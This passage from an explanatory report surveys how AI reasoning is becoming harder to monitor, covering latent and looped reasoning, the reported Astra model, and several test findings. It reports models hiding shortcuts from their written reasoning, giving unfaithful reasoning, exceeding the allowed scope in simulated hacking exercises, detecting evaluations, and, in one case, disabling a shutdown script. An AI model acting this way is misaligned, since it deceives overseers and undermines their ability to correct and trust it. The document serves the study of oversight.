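Coconut's reasoning was shorter than written reasoning on both tasks, but its answers were more accurate only on the puzzles. Hao and colleagues made the model switch back to words early. The probabilities it then gave to possible next steps suggested that one vector could represent several of them at once, whereas a written step usually follows only one.

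Jonas Geiping and colleagues (2025) took a different approach in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. Their model runs some of its layers repeatedly before it produces each token. If x is the text so far, it computes:

e = P(x)

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1 to r

output = C(sᵣ)

P, R and C are small stacks of layers, and s₀ is a list of random numbers. P and C have two layers each and run once. R has four layers and runs r times, each time combining the text with the result of the previous loop. With 32 loops, a token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, but the model stores weights for only eight. The model had 3.5 billion parameters, and its results on reasoning tests kept improving with more loops, up to about as much computation as an ordinary model with 50 billion parameters uses.

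Both methods remove steps that people could have read. A reader can find the line where a written solution went wrong. Researchers can record and alter a vector, but to interpret it they need the same methods as for any other internal activity. When Geiping and colleagues plotted how the looping state moved, it settled for many tokens but kept circling for some, such as an important number in a maths problem. The plots indicate where the model is doing something unusual, but not what it is working out.

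Looping hides less of the reasoning than Coconut does, because the model still writes a token after each set of loops and passes forward only that token and what attention ordinarily carries.

### Whether leading models work this way

As far as is publicly known, no leading model in 2026 feeds vectors back in place of words. Looping has come closer to use in leading models. In early September, *The Information* reported that OpenAI's Astra loops over its layers. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues objected that the story had caused undue alarm, and said that the company had limited the looping to protect the model's readable reasoning. Pachocki, who also signed the 2025 statement, put the depth of Astra's computation "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

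If that is right, the looping matters less than the headlines suggested. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, explains that reusing layers adds computation between one token and the next, as a larger model's extra layers do, and does not suppress written reasoning. Running 32 layers twice makes a model about as deep as one with 64 layers.

The difference is that looping is easy to increase. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, worried that Astra might have a "dial" that OpenAI had set low but could turn up with little effort. To get a similar effect, developers of an ordinary transformer would have to train a deeper model. But it isn't clear that turning the dial up would be worthwhile. The largest published looped model uses only two loops, according to a research summary in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* that was written by an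 AI and mostly not checked by the paper's human author.

Researchers also disagree about how much hidden depth should cause concern. Fabien Roger proposed that a model still reasons mainly in text if it performs no more than 100,000 sequential operations without passing information through words. GPT-3 performs 400 per pass, so it could loop through 250 passes without using words and still be within this limit. Geoffrey Irving considers limits of this kind far too generous. Specialists in circuit complexity, the study of what computations of a given depth can do, told him that a depth limit rules out little unless it is very low.

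An estimate from open models supports him, suggesting that a model needs only 1.3 times as many layers to double the length of problem it can solve without writing anything. If that rate held, doubling the layers would make that length about six times as great. The researchers are not confident in the exact figure, and looping the same layers probably adds less than new layers would. But even "within a factor of two" could noticeably change how much a model needs to write.

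### Models that need to write less

AISI tracks this in its tests of new models. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which AISI published in December 2026, reports that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

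One test measures the hardest maths problems that a model can solve without writing any working. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, reports that Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model. An earlier AISI estimate, in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warned that Astra's figure might be too high if the model had seen some of the problems in training.

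An outside group had trouble measuring Astra. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* used 37 sets of tasks to estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Astra scored at least 98 per cent on ten of the sets, which left too few hard tasks to find where it begins to fail. On the tasks with short answers, the plain calculation gave 2.5 hours. When the researchers added ten hypothetical sets of longer tasks and assumed that Astra would fail them all, the estimate fell to about 19 minutes, with a likely range of 8 minutes to an hour. The estimate for GPT-5.5 was about 3 minutes.

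One commenter objected to the imaginary failures and would say only that the answer was probably above 8 minutes, if a single figure makes sense. Astra followed chains of ten lookups perfectly without writing any steps, but solved only 15 per cent of KenKen number puzzles. A single time therefore doesn't predict which tasks a model can do silently, though all these measurements suggest a large increase.

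Astra is not a clean test of whether legibility falls without a new architecture, because looping may explain part of the increase. A study of how models develop separates the causes better. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, finds that models reason better without writing when their perplexity after pretraining is lower. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and perplexity is another way of stating its loss:

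perplexity = e^L

The loss forecast for Chinchilla, 1.94, gives a perplexity of about 7, which means the model is as uncertain about the next token, on average, as if it had to choose among seven equally likely ones. Some changes of architecture also improved silent reasoning, so the study does not rule out looping as a contributing cause.

One plausible reason for the link is that much of the text people write gives answers without the working, so a model has to reach the answer in a single pass to predict such text well. Developers cannot easily avoid the effect, because lower perplexity is one of their main goals. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link and calls on all leading laboratories to publish how the two measures move together in their own models.

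The reasoning Astra does write down is also less informative than before. According to OpenAI's system card, its chains of thought are shorter, and more of them are empty or nearly empty. AISI found that people could generally follow them, but that they were more compressed and contained more phrases with no clear meaning. Outside users usually get only a summary of the reasoning, and in AISI's tests on long tasks, up to 80 per cent of the summaries were missing. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) notes that models may be getting safer even as they get harder to monitor.

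### Google's accidental experiment

Developers can also damage written reasoning by trying to improve it. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. The number of shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, so anyone who judged the training by reading the reasoning would have thought the training was working.

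But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. A model can avoid a penalty on its text either by not taking shortcuts or by not writing about them, and training does not distinguish between the two.

Google gave the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. OpenAI has a similar policy and, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, worries that even training models to reason more briefly or readably could make their written reasoning a less reliable record. Developers who want a reliable record may therefore have to leave some undesirable reasoning uncorrected.

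The policy conflicts with some safety methods, which reward a model for each good step of reasoning. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, accepts that such training might turn out to be the right choice even if the reasoning became less useful as evidence. Google's result does not settle that question, because its penalty was a mistake and not a carefully designed method. The result does show that developers would need some other way to check whether the behaviour had improved along with the text.

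### How often the text gives the real cause

A chain of thought is faithful if it gives the reasons that produced the answer. Researchers can test this by changing something in the question and seeing whether the answer changes. If it does, they know one cause of the answer and can check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions the hints that change their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option, and looked at cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. Both models are now old, and these hints are easy to leave out of the written reasoning because using them takes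 no effort. A long calculation that the model could not do in one pass would be harder to leave out.

Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, turned this idea into a broader set of tests. In some, a second model reads the reasoning and decides whether an added hint affected the answer. In others, it works out which steps the first model took, or predicts a property of the result, such as whether the code cheats. Always answering "yes" would catch every case, so the score also depends on avoiding false alarms:

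score = (share of real cases caught) × (share of innocent cases cleared)

A reader that catches 80 per cent of real cases and correctly rules out 90 per cent of the others scores 0.72, while one that always answers "yes" scores 0.

On these tests, Astra's reasoning was less revealing than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most reasoning lengths. Much of the gap disappeared when both models wrote at length, which suggests that Astra's reasoning mainly leaves things out. But long reasoning did not help in one set of health questions. A patient's opinion changed Astra's typical answers, yet its reasoning gave a medical argument that seemed independent of that opinion. Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did, so people who read only the chain of thought would have missed an influence that was disclosed in the final answers.

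Written reasoning has also become easier to separate from the computation that produces the answer. In another test in the system card, users tell a model how to write its reasoning, for example in lower-case letters only. In chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed such instructions 1.7 per cent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 per cent and Astra 60.9 per cent. When told to think about something else while answering a question about a historical official, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly. The written reasoning may therefore be unrelated to the answer if the answer is a fact the model can recall in one pass.

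Longer reasoning is still hard for models to control. This fits the example of Michel's rule, in which a model can choose what to write only while it doesn't need the text to hold intermediate results.

### How far it helps people foresee actions

A chain of thought, unlike a record of an agent's actions, often appears before the agent acts, so people or programs can use it to predict what the agent will do. It can also contain information that the action lacks. For example, a model's wrong exam answers look the same whether it lacked the knowledge or failed on purpose, but its reasoning may show which. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled its shutdown script, DeepMind's researchers used its written reasoning to investigate why.

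Access to a model's reasoning helps monitors more for some models than for others. In METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), it raised a monitoring model's detection rate for unauthorised side tasks by over 50 percentage points for GPT-5, but by much less for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This may be because METR had only summaries of Claude's reasoning, or because Claude's actions were already enough to reveal the side tasks.

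A model's written reasoning can be a poor predictor of its behaviour, even when the model clearly discusses the limits of its task. AISI put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where the internet seemed to be available by accident and attacking outside software projects was out of scope. In a group of runs chosen because they were likely to lead to such attacks, Astra considered the scope in its reasoning every time and still often went beyond it.

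The wording of the task predicted Astra's behaviour better. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra showed the unwanted behaviour in 60 of 499 runs, or about 12 per cent. When they ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often wrote that the environment might be simulated, and it was. AISI does not yet know how much this affected Astra's actions, so the rates may not hold for real systems.

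Testers use the same written reasoning to judge how far they can trust their tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that in 41.1 per cent of samples at a high reasoning setting, and 50.6 per cent at the highest, Astra wrote that it was being tested. Such counts include only the suspicions a model writes down. If later models write less, the counts could fall even though the models recognise just as many tests, and the tests would seem more trustworthy than they are.

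Recent models can also avoid monitors more often than earlier ones when told to, though OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal reasoning that it needed to write down. Written reasoning is therefore still most useful for forecasting actions that take long planning, and least useful for the growing number that a model can work out in one pass. Some of these actions may be dangerous, because a harmful act doesn't always need a long plan.

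Developers have begun preparing to rely less on written reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards monitoring internal activity directly, partly for this reason, and OpenAI is investigating the same approach. OpenAI wrote in Astra's system card that it would not accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations. It released Astra despite the decline because, in its tests, the model respected security restrictions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did.
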